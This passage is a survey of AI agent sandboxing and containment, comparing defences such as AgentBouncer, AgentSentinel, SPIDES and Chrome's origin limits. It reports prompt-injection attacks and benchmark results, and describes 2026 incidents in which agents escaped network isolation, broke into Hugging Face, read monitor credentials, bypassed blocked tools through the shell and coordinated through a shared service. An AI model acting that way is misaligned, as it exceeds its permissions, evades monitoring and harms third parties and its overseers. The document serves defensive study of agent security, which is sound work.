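AgentSentinel, the system most similar to AgentBouncer, records operating system events and uses fixed rules and a language model to judge the sensitive ones. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentSentinel* that the defence had an average success rate of 79.6% on their own 60 scenarios. When they removed the system events and let the model judge only the tool calls, the rate fell to 29.2%. This independently supports Joos and Pradel's main argument that a defence needs to know what a tool actually does.

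The two papers differ on when AgentSentinel acts. Hu and colleagues write that it suspends a sensitive operation until the check is complete. Joos and Pradel found that it judged events after they had happened and then stopped the process. In 24 attacks, the full harm occurred even though AgentSentinel stopped the program. In 37 more, some of the harm occurred before the stop, such as an incomplete transfer of stolen data. Both descriptions could be accurate if the program pauses only after the current system call finishes, but neither paper settles this.

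About 115 attacks succeeded against AgentSentinel, so most of them did not depend on a late reaction. Some succeeded because AgentSentinel did not monitor the relevant type of event, and others because it lacked the information to recognise the danger. It could not examine the content of web requests, and it judged the attacker's connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks, compared with two for AgentBouncer. A check made before the action also needs enough information to prevent harm.

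AgentSentinel also limits the time it spends checking each process. Once that time runs out, the process continues without further checks, although AgentSentinel still records its actions. This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but it favors convenience in a case where Sandlock would refuse the action.

### How far the results reach

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with attacks fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would study its decisions and revise the attacks until they worked. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter that had stopped every fixed injection let 28% of adapted ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences built on system-level principles, including Progent, resisted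 adapted attacks better.

It is hard to predict from this how AgentBouncer would fare. It intercepts actions at the system level, but its difficult decisions depend on a model that reads text an attacker may have influenced. Attacks that put text into the user's task succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks. Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel with five attacks aimed at its own components, and across four models it stopped 17 of 20 attempts. That test was small, but AgentBouncer has had no equivalent.

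The success rate also varied by category. All 36 successful attacks were in six of the 17 categories. Those six contained 120 attacks, so the success rate there was 30%. An attacker could concentrate on those categories.

However, most of the 36 successes were partial steps, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Counting these as successes is strict, and AgentBouncer might still have blocked the next step. In five cases from another category, the arbiter received a program's request to write to a file but not the content to be written. Joos and Pradel suggest including the content. Two successes came from saved approvals that were too broad.

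AgentBouncer stops checking when the agent's task ends, so it does not cover code that the agent writes but that runs later, for example in an automated build. It is also not designed to prevent poor code. Joos and Pradel assume that the user's task is legitimate, apart from any text an attacker has added, and they trust the agent software, the kernel, the installed system programs and the company that provides the model. They do not explain how AgentBouncer handles the gap between check and use, which Sandlock takes steps to close.

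To show that fixed rules are not enough, Joos and Pradel also removed the arbiter and refused everything the preset rules did not allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24% of the tasks, mainly because it could not save changes to the project. An ordinary operating-system sandbox with a writable project folder and a network allowlist, like the ones in Claude Code and Codex, would allow those changes and might have stopped many of the same attacks without consulting a model. None of the six baselines was such a sandbox, so the comparison does not measure how much the arbiter would add to one.

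### Resting a permission on a model's judgment

AgentBouncer nearly meets Anderson's requirement that every request go through the monitor, at least for the kinds of system call it covers. It does not meet the requirement that people can analyse the monitor completely, because the arbiter may answer the same question differently another time and nobody can list in advance every request it will allow. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that AgentBouncer gives no formal guarantee and recommend using it alongside least privilege and other safeguards.

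Its quality also depends on the model. When Joos and Pradel replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both the agent and the arbiter, the share of successful attacks fell to 7.65%. Because they changed both, the improvement may have come from either.

Claude Code's auto mode also lets a model grant permission, but the model judges tool calls rather than system calls. Joos and Pradel count auto mode among the defences that cannot monitor what happens inside a tool, though they did not test it. Unlike auto mode, AgentBouncer gives its model the agent's explanations. These explanations provide context on why a tool is running, but a manipulated agent can also use them to influence the decision.

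Other designs use a model but don't let it make the final decision. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) tests a hybrid in which a model comments on each call, but fixed rules determine the outcome. This keeps decisions predictable, but whoever writes the rules again has to anticipate the agent's work.

Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane lets the agent turn instructions into precise rules, because the agent has already read the project and the task. For example, "Run the tests before committing" becomes a rule that blocks a commit until the project's actual test command has succeeded. The kernel then enforces the rule consistently, even if a script makes the commit. The user or operator can load other rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions to these but cannot loosen them.

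On 361 personal-assistant tasks, ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. A model wrote the safety rules for each task before it began. ActPlane slowed agents' work by only 1.9%, because programs don't have to wait for a model to answer. As with Progent, a model may still write a bad rule or omit a necessary one. But a person can read the rules before they take effect, unlike the judgments the arbiter makes in the middle of a command.

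AgentBouncer can also decide some calls by preset rules, which it checks before consulting its arbiter model. A preset refusal overrides a preset approval. An owner who knows that no task will need the private key in the home folder can therefore block access to it with a rule, and neither the agent's explanation nor an attacker's text can then lead the arbiter to allow it.

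## How agents compare with mobile apps and web scripts

An owner who denies an agent access to a private key, whatever reason the agent gives, restricts it much as a phone restricts an app or a browser restricts a script. The more closely an agent resembles an app or a script, the better the protections used on phones and in browsers will work for it.

| | Mobile app | Web script | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
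| What the sandbox confines | One app, with any libraries it includes | All the scripts of one origin | Tool calls and, in some designs, the programs they start |
| Who wrote the code | A developer, who signs it | The website, and anyone whose scripts it loads | A company wrote the runtime, but the model composes the actions |
| When its behaviour is known | Largely before installation | When the page loads | When the model requests an action, or later for a shell command |
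| What names its identity | A signature, plus a user ID or container | Its origin | Usually the user's own account |
| Who grants permission | The user, the platform and sometimes a store reviewer | The user for a camera or location, other servers for their own data | The user, an administrator or a second model |
| What the boundary separates | One app from other apps and the system | One origin from another | A folder, container or set of tools from everything else |
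| What happens on refusal | The app gets an error, and a feature usually fails | The script gets an error | The model reads the refusal and may try another way |

### Actions composed during the task

An app's code normally stays the same between updates, so a store can review it and the developer can list every permission it might need. A website's owner can change its scripts at any time, which makes review impractical, so browsers give scripts very little access. Many agents are as unpredictable as a script and have nearly as much access as a desktop program.

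Pirch and colleagues propose app-style permissions for skills, which are packages that teach an agent a new kind of task. A weather skill, for example, would declare the permissions it needs and could not read email. But most skills describe how to reach a goal and are not programs. The model chooses the tools as it works, so the same skill can produce different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. A list of permissions can still limit a skill, but nobody can work out from the skill's text exactly which permissions it needs.

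Some skills also include their own programs. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had documented hundreds of malicious skills by February 2026. Li and colleagues report that agents install skills without a signature or a list of permissions, both of which Android required from its first version.

### Many sources in one context

Unlike a script, an agent has no single origin, because its context can hold the user's request and text from a dozen websites. The agent can read a bill on one site and type the amount into another, much as a person would. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because no script has read another site's data.

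Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such copying leaks private data. They built imitation pages covering ten kinds of private data, such as bank and pharmacy accounts, and imitations of five kinds of places to post, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, a browser's agent handled private data on one page, then visited a second page where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal that data. The researchers counted a leak only if the exact data appeared on the second page.

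In the published results, ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, leaked data in a total of 99 of 150 runs. This is a rough estimate because each combination of pages had only three runs. Without planted instructions, the agents did not leak data between separate pages. In another test, a page displayed a private page from another site in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarise everything into a text box. BrowserOS, an open-source browser, copied private data from the framed page into the box every time, with no attacker involved.

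Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, which labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data. SOPGuard prompts the user before the agent writes the data to a different origin. It stopped every leak in their tests and slowed the browser by 2–6%. But it depends on the user paying attention, and many ordinary tasks cross origins.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary. It is not sufficient because an agent can leak account details into a public comment on the same site. Nor is it necessary, because a user may well want an agent to collect laptop specifications from several shops and save them in a note-taking app. Their system, SPIDES, instead labels individual parts of a page:

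1. The user lists the websites they trust. The operators of those sites mark which parts of a page are trustworthy and who may read them. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public.
2. SPIDES replaces risky parts with placeholders before the agent receives the page. On a shop's page, the agent can read the price, but the customer reviews and the user's saved card number are hidden.
3. As in CaMeL, the agent can have a second model without tools process the hidden text. It can also reveal the text to itself, but then its whole context takes on the text's restrictions.
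4. Before each action, SPIDES checks the labels. Untrusted text must not have influenced an action on a trusted site, where the user may have an account, and data may go only to sites that are allowed to read it. If an action breaks either rule, SPIDES asks the user.

The rule for step 2 is short. Let I_ctx be the trust level of the agent's context and R_ctx the set of parties that may read everything in it. SPIDES hides an element with trust level I and readers R if

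(I_ctx = trusted and I = untrusted) or R_ctx ⊄ R.

The second condition holds when someone who may read the agent's current context may not read the new element.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose the model's reply whenever the model had read untrusted text. No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53–73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard did worse here than in its own tests partly because this set included leaks within one site, which SOPGuard is not designed to stop. SPIDES completed 67–86% of the harmless tasks.

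The perfect score depends on correct labels, and website operators would have to add them. SPIDES treats any unlabelled part of a trusted site as trustworthy and public, so an operator who forgot to label the reviews would let an attacker's text through. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest treating unlabelled content as untrusted and private, but then the agent could do little on a site until its operator had labelled it.

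### The user's own authority

Unlike an Android app, a coding agent usually has no identity of its own. Li and colleagues describe it as running "at ring 0", the processor's most privileged mode, because an instruction in a file or a downloaded skill can make it act with all the user's rights.

The comparison is somewhat exaggerated. The kernel still blocks an agent from doing anything the user isn't allowed to do, and a sandbox can restrict the agent's access further. But on a personal computer, the files an attacker would want are usually the user's own.

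Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, explains that Chrome's business version applies an employee's access rules to the employee's agent, so the agent cannot open data that the employee cannot. Least privilege would go further and limit the agent to the part of that access its task requires.

### Two tests of the operating-system analogy

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four assistants that run on a user's own machine. OpenClaw is the popular original, IronClaw is a reimplementation focused on security, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The attacker could send the assistant messages or supply a skill, and tried to reach something off limits, such as another user's data or the assistant's own settings.

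Each assistant ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. A kernel monitor recorded what the assistant did, so the results did not depend on what the assistant reported. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Assistant | Attacks that applied | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 12 | 7 |
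| Nanobot | 15 | 7 |
| NemoClaw | 16 | 11 |

Nanobot did slightly better than IronClaw relative to the number of applicable attacks, but only after the researchers turned on its sandbox, which is off by default. NemoClaw's sandbox protected the assistant's program and settings and blocked unapproved web requests. But because it surrounds the whole assistant, it could not keep one user's data from another user of the same assistant. None of the four prevented that leak or messages to strangers.

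The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With GPT-5.5, six attacks still succeeded against IronClaw, but only five of the 16 succeeded against OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues did not adapt the OpenClaw attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better. They conclude that the choice of model has little effect on many of the attacks, but the OpenClaw results show that a more cautious model helped. Its refusals are still not a dependable boundary.

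Li and colleagues started from operating system textbooks instead of known attacks, which let them notice protections that agents lack entirely. Of the mechanisms they compared, 11 carry over to agents intact, 65 are missing, 26 depend on the model's cooperation or on a check that actions can bypass by another route, and 14 work differently in agents. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four, including sandboxing, are at the boundary between the agent and its host.

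They then ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs, a script issued tool calls in place of the model, to test what the runtime would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model chose the actions, with five runs per condition. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, added detail for seven and changed the verdict for two.

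The main finding, that checks often cover only one tool, was clearest in Gemini CLI. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool had no such check. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. An agent can improvise when it receives an error, whereas an app can only do what its developer planned for that case.

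All three agents' shells could write outside the project in the mode that bypasses approvals. But Codex's default sandbox covers the shell, so existing tools can fix the problem. The experiments used only one model and ran without an interactive user, who might have stopped some of the actions.

In all 45 experimental runs where one agent started another, the second could write outside the project if and only if the first could. Operating systems keep security logs where the programs being logged cannot change them, but in other experiments Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own records in bypass mode.

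Li and colleagues simulated failures, such as empty replies and dropped connections, in the models that approve actions for Claude Code and Codex. In all ten tests, the agent's action stayed blocked.

### Where the researchers disagree

The two teams give the parts of an agent different roles. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and its context as memory, so they want to divide the context and give each tool call only the data it needs. Li and colleagues treat the model and its context as the processor, which they leave off their list. They look for missing protections in the surrounding software, such as reliable logs, spending limits and a way to undo a half-finished task. An agent that follows either team's advice could still lack most of what the other recommends.

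Pirch and colleagues excluded coding agents because their environments and tools are more tightly controlled. Codex's default sandbox supports that reason, but Li and colleagues' results weaken it, because they found that the leading coding agents also had checks that covered one tool and missed another. The two teams ran different tests, so their results cannot settle which kind of agent is safer.

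Pirch and colleagues are more optimistic about existing techniques, and expect that combining the protections scattered across the four assistants would improve security without new research. Li and colleagues identify five problems that current operating system defences cannot solve. One is that an agent receives errors as ordinary text, so whoever writes an error message can influence the agent's next action. NemoClaw's results fit Li and colleagues' view that a sandbox around an agent leaves its interior unprotected. Pirch and colleagues partly agree, since they also call for separate contexts and tamper-resistant logs.

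Both teams study agents that people already use, while the builders of agent operating systems, such as AIOS and AgentKernel, want to put a new layer beneath the agents. Li and colleagues object that a coding agent already does an operating system's job, since it allocates the computer's resources, controls access to them and keeps information between sessions. They would therefore add the missing protections to the agent itself. Current users could get these through an update, but each vendor would have to build them. A new layer could enforce the same rules for many agents once their developers had moved them onto it.

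### Origin limits for Chrome's agent

Chrome's agent, which uses Google's Gemini models, works in a browser where the user may be logged in to many sites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that an attacker who controlled an unrestricted agent could in effect bypass Site Isolation. Google's answer is to limit the origins that the agent may use for each task. It may read pages from one set of origins, and it may also click and type on a second set. If the user wants the ingredients of a recipe, for example, the agent needs only to read the recipe site but has to fill a cart on the shop's site. The design works as follows:

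1. The main model proposes a site. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides whether the site is relevant to the task.
2. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including adverts in frames on a permitted page.
3. Before each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic receives a description of the action, but not the page. It rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal.
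4. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also pause before it makes a purchase or sends a message.

A web address can itself carry stolen data, so Chrome also restricts addresses that the model writes to known public ones.

These limits give an agent something like a script's origin, but one that changes with the task. The browser enforces them, but models help decide which sites are relevant, and a wrong decision would widen the agent's access. The design also lets data from any readable origin reach any writable one. If a task needs both the user's email and a public forum, the origin sets would not prevent a leak between them, and Chrome would rely on the critic and the user's confirmation to stop it.

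Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could act. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to test the system but gives no success rates. By August 2026, Google was offering researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries, according to Berschadski.

### Agents on phones and desktops

On Android, an agent can use another app by operating its screen as a person would, or by calling functions that the app's developer offers, such as "create note". Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* gives the example of a user who wants the ingredients from a recipe in Lisa's email added to a shopping list. The agent calls a search function in the email app, picks out the ingredients and calls a function in the shopping app to add them.

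An Android agent needs a special permission to call another app's functions. Google's *android.app.appfunctions* describes agents as "trusted, system-privileged applications", so an ordinary downloaded app does not qualify. Changes to Android's source code in 2025 added a list of valid agents (Liao's *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags*) and a record of which agent may use which app (Myren's *Add app function access internal service*). In May 2026, Google was still testing the connection to Gemini privately with a small number of apps.

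According to Google's *AppFunctionManager*, an agent gets "always allow" access to an app unless the app's developer has opted in to user control. Users can restrict or block that access in the settings. This default is closer to early Android's practice of granting permissions at installation than to the prompts that replaced it. Google presents the default as a way to keep older apps working and plans to stop honouring the developer's setting in a future release.

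Since Android 17, an app that provides a function can no longer identify the agent calling it. Android's contacts provider can check its caller's permission, but apps that offer functions to agents must let the system decide which agents may call them. Google wants functions to behave the same way for every caller.

None of these checks tracks data as it moves between apps. In the recipe example, Lisa wrote the email, but an attacker could have written it just as easily. The agent reads the text into its context and then acts in a second app. Each app's sandbox works as designed, but the agent connects the two apps, just as it connects websites in a browser.

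For agents that operate an app's screen, Google's *Android's Agentic Future* promises that Gemini will start a task only when the user asks and will use only the apps the user allows. Gemini is meant to ask before it buys anything, and a notification that the user can't dismiss stays on the screen while it works. Google also planned a history of which assistants had used which apps in the past 24 hours. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* reported that a test version of Android had a new settings page for agents.

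Android has stricter limits for phones used for work. Google's *What's new for enterprise in Android 17* explains that agents cannot automate apps inside a work profile, the separate area of a phone that holds an employer's apps and data. On company-owned phones, administrators can also turn off automation elsewhere. Under these rules, nobody has to decide what a task requires, but all useful automation is blocked too.

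Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, also lets developers declare actions that Siri and other system features can run. Developers can limit an action to unlocked devices or have it ask the user for confirmation. In late 2025, Microsoft began testing a Windows 11 feature that gives an agent its own user account and a separate desktop session. Windows can then set the agent's access to files separately from the user's, much as Android does for apps. This separation doesn't extend to websites where the agent signs in as the user, because the site has no separate account to restrict.

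## Containment failures of 2026 and the argument over its limits

An agent with its own account, its own sandbox and a narrow set of permissions can still do harm. The failures that companies and researchers reported in 2026 show four ways in which this happens:

- The boundary has a flaw, so the software lets through an action that the rules forbid.
- The agent uses a permitted path for a purpose that nobody approved.
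- The harm lies inside the scope, because the agent misuses an action that the task requires.
- The rules are too loose, or nobody has switched them on.

Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Better isolation software can repair a flawed boundary, for example, but it can't stop an agent from deleting the wrong records in a database it has to edit. A serious incident can combine several of these failures.

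### Flaws in the boundary

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code with the same cause. A coding project can include agent settings that name commands to run automatically. Claude Code processed files from a newly opened project before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a stranger's project could run code on the user's computer without consent.

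The trust prompt worked, but the tool processed the project's settings before the user answered it, so answering "no" would have made the user no safer. Complete mediation, as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it, also covers start-up. Anthropic now waits until the user has accepted the prompt before processing these settings, and advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

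### Permitted paths

Anthropic counts both the Claude Cowork leak and its own credentials exercise as cases where data left by a route the rules allowed.

Inbound paths have the same weakness. A connector is the software that links an agent to a service such as GitHub. Even if a company audits a connector and finds nothing wrong, the connector can still deliver a file containing an attacker's instructions, because the audit covered the software and not the data that passes through it.

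The operator has to narrow the permission itself, because no improvement to the sandbox's code solves this problem. Lampson's work on confinement suggests that some leakage will remain however narrow the permission becomes.

### Harm inside the scope

Some harmful actions are ones the agent needs permission to take. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents cause such harm, using 716 tasks, each with its own small software project inside a Docker container. The agent received an ordinary request and could edit files and run commands without anyone reviewing its actions first.

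In some of the tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project's files or in a tool's output. In others there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a dangerous one, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, the request sounds reasonable, but notes or settings in the project show that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

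After each run, software checked the agent's commands and the changes to the project against a list of harmful patterns. A language model then looked for harm that the patterns had missed, such as damage from several individually harmless steps. The model could add violations but not remove any that the software had found.

The main measure is the share of runs with a safety violation, after leaving out those where the agent was incapable:

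violation rate = harmful runs / (all runs − incapable runs)

Incapable runs include failures and unnecessary refusals, so a model cannot improve its score by doing nothing. The researchers tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the two models from American companies had these results:

| Situation | Tasks | Average of all models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions from an attacker | 289 | 70.1% | 43.7% | 64.0% |
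| A choice between safe and dangerous methods | 186 | 68.3% | 60.2% | 60.6% |
| Warnings in the project | 241 | 82.5% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| All tasks | 716 | | 54.7% | 63.9% |

Opus 4.6 was more likely to do harm without an attacker than with one. Its training against prompt injection had probably helped it resist hidden instructions, but could not help it choose a careful way to do legitimate work. Across all models, misunderstanding the task explained 47.7% of harmful runs, and obeying an injected instruction explained 25.4%.

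Across all runs, including those where it was incapable of doing the task, Opus 4.6 completed 31.0% of the tasks safely. It caused a violation in about 47%, refused for a good reason in 7.7%, and failed or needlessly refused in the remaining 14.5%.

Every task in the test contained a trap, so these rates do not show how often agents do harm in everyday work. Recommending an unsafe action could also count as a violation, even if the agent never took it. The network services were simulated, and the containers lacked the access controls of a real company. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. But the software around the model made little difference to the result. When the researchers ran 100 of the tasks with three different agent loops, the average violation rate stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%.

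More capable models were not reliably safer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was incapable of the task in about half as many runs as the older DeepSeek-V3, but it had a higher violation rate (79.6% compared with 72.4%). Hu, Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets further into a task has more chances to do damage.

A sandbox can prevent some of the violations in *SABER*, such as sending data to an outside server, but not a reckless change to a database that the agent has to edit. Backups and reversible changes, like those in Sandlock, are more useful for the second kind.

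OpenAI describes a milder case from its own offices. An agent noticed that a resource it had been using was gone and began exploring its owner's other machines without a good reason. These were within its permissions. It also tried to enter other employees' machines, but the access rules blocked it as designed. OpenAI judged the behaviour to be of low severity, and a new monitoring system missed it in a replay.

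### Rules that are missing or switched off

Some agents' rules exist only as text in the prompt, and the model may ignore them. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models under four prompt conditions, one of which added no rules.

Researchers ran 600 attack scenarios in two forms. In one, the model answered in text, and another model judged whether it had gone along with the attack. In the other, the model had working tools in a sandbox, and software checked for harmful changes. The sandbox version produced 347 cases of harm, and in 291 of them (84%) the model had passed the text version of the same scenario. Each version was a separate run, so a model may have behaved differently by chance. Even so, a company that tests only its agent's text answers will miss many harmful actions.

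Protective software can also fail because it does not cover the work that turns out to be dangerous. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly in the uses it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the monitoring did not cover every training run or other use in which a model had tools.

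### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, during an internal security evaluation at OpenAI, AI models got past network isolation through a service they had permission to use. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe activity of its kind the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model that only staff could use. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

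OpenAI had several opportunities to act earlier:

- Months before the incident, two employees told executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so that the models could come out on time. This is from a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) quotes in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.
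- In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the internet from their sandbox. The evaluation continued, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving around the internal network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
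- On 4 July, an internal service that the agents were using broke down, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, criticises the company for rebuilding the service without fixing a known flaw in its operating system.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes more bluntly that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Sabin's account fits the events of May better, because a model reaching the internet from an isolated network is direct evidence that the isolation has failed. Staff did not need hindsight to recognise that.

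Constantin reports that during the incident the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Anderson required that a monitor be protected from tampering, which is hard if the monitored program can obtain the monitor's credentials.

OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to exit.

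Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI still treats the problem as more ordinary than it is. OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own reasoning, while a separate investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research quotes it. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot easily judge how far the models understood that they were breaking the rules.

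Laboratories other than OpenAI have had such incidents. Green writes that Anthropic found similar ones in its own security evaluations, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta gained access to real organisations during tests.

### What OpenAI changed in August

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with a possible route to the internet. It let this work resume case by case under stricter controls. It also paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run.

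The new controls are meant to prevent one broken component from opening a path to the internet or another internal network. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced programs' permanent access.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring at the same time. Small detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's available reasoning and its tool calls. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

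### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent training on a search task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's safety measures, gives the timing of the response. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

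Detection had improved since May, when the evaluation simply continued. Stopping the model now took longer than detecting the problem, and much longer than the half-hour the August procedure allowed for ruling out a false alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's kill switch had failed.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated the cause and added blocks at two independent layers, so that a mistake in one alone could not restore the connection. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a laboratory should have to document the safety of each advanced training run of this type before continuing it. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

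### Offline training and a faster stop

In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places this in a wider plan. According to 日本時事新聞, three layers now surround the training work:

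1. A sandbox restricts what each model can do.
2. A virtual machine separates the work from the computer beneath it.
3. Network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these layers. The monitoring alerts the security team and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has reached the internet anyway.

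OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that covers all use of models in the company's research and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each experiment. The delay occurs because the servers briefly cache an earlier permission to run, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder had warned about. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

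If Control Room fails, the research models stop too. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it also interrupts legitimate work.

The 35-second limit starts only when a person decides to stop the model or an automated rule triggers a stop. At Hugging Face, the agents did much of their damage within 13 hours, so a 35-second halt would have prevented most of it if triggered early. The limit would not have helped in June, when staff received an alert and chose to continue.

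Offline training also protects only one stage of a model's life. Before a public release, OpenAI's employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet, the company's chat system and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. At this stage the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and monitoring, and it generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-review. A model must pass behavioural tests before it moves from one stage to the next.

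### Whether a virtual machine is enough

Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own products is fairly encouraging about isolation, since the standard parts held and only the company's own additions failed. Anthropic's explanation is that skilled attackers have been testing the standard parts for much longer. It therefore advises developers to use standard parts where possible and to focus their reviews on whatever they add.

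Four months later, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, reached a gloomier conclusion. It quotes a tester who gave GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, the chance to break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The model succeeded often enough to convince the tester that "an off-the-shelf VM is not enough" for an agent with strong hacking skills. Virtual machines imitate many devices and features, and each one, even a display, adds code that may contain a flaw.

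Containers provide weaker isolation because they share the host's kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain" such agents, which can find and combine flaws in that kernel.

The best reply to the tester comes from the same tests. The agent also attacked Firecracker, virtual machine software that its developers kept small for security, but did not escape. It froze the machine through flaws in the Linux kernel that Linux's developers have since fixed, and the tester thought it might have escaped with more time. Anderson would not have accepted the failed attempt as proof of safety either, but the contrast supports the old advice to keep the mechanism small.

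A developer of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, gave a similar reply about one of the flaws. It was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed, and the developer thought QEMU should drop it. Operators can therefore make an ordinary virtual machine safer by turning off unused features, although somebody has to know which ones are unused.

One reader of the blog doubted that the agent would have done as well without being able to look up security research online. Another pointed out that virtual machines were originally designed to let trusted systems share a computer, and recommended using a separate machine with few connections for anything dangerous. Neither objection shows that an ordinary virtual machine is a complete defence, but both suggest that what else an agent can access affects how well a boundary holds.

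OpenAI's results support the tester's main point. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings of the company's own attack tests. OpenAI still uses virtual machines, but as one of three layers.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic reported which parts had failed in products used for ordinary work, where few agents have any reason to attack a hypervisor. The tester measured what a specialised model could do when its goal was to break out. Anthropic's design for Claude Cowork also allows for some failure inside the virtual machine. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the machine's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent took complete control inside.

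### Agents that share a service

Even strong isolation of each agent may not be enough if several agents use the same service. Green describes how agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation systems used a shared internal service as a message board and began to divide up work. The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but each agent could write something to the service that others would later read.

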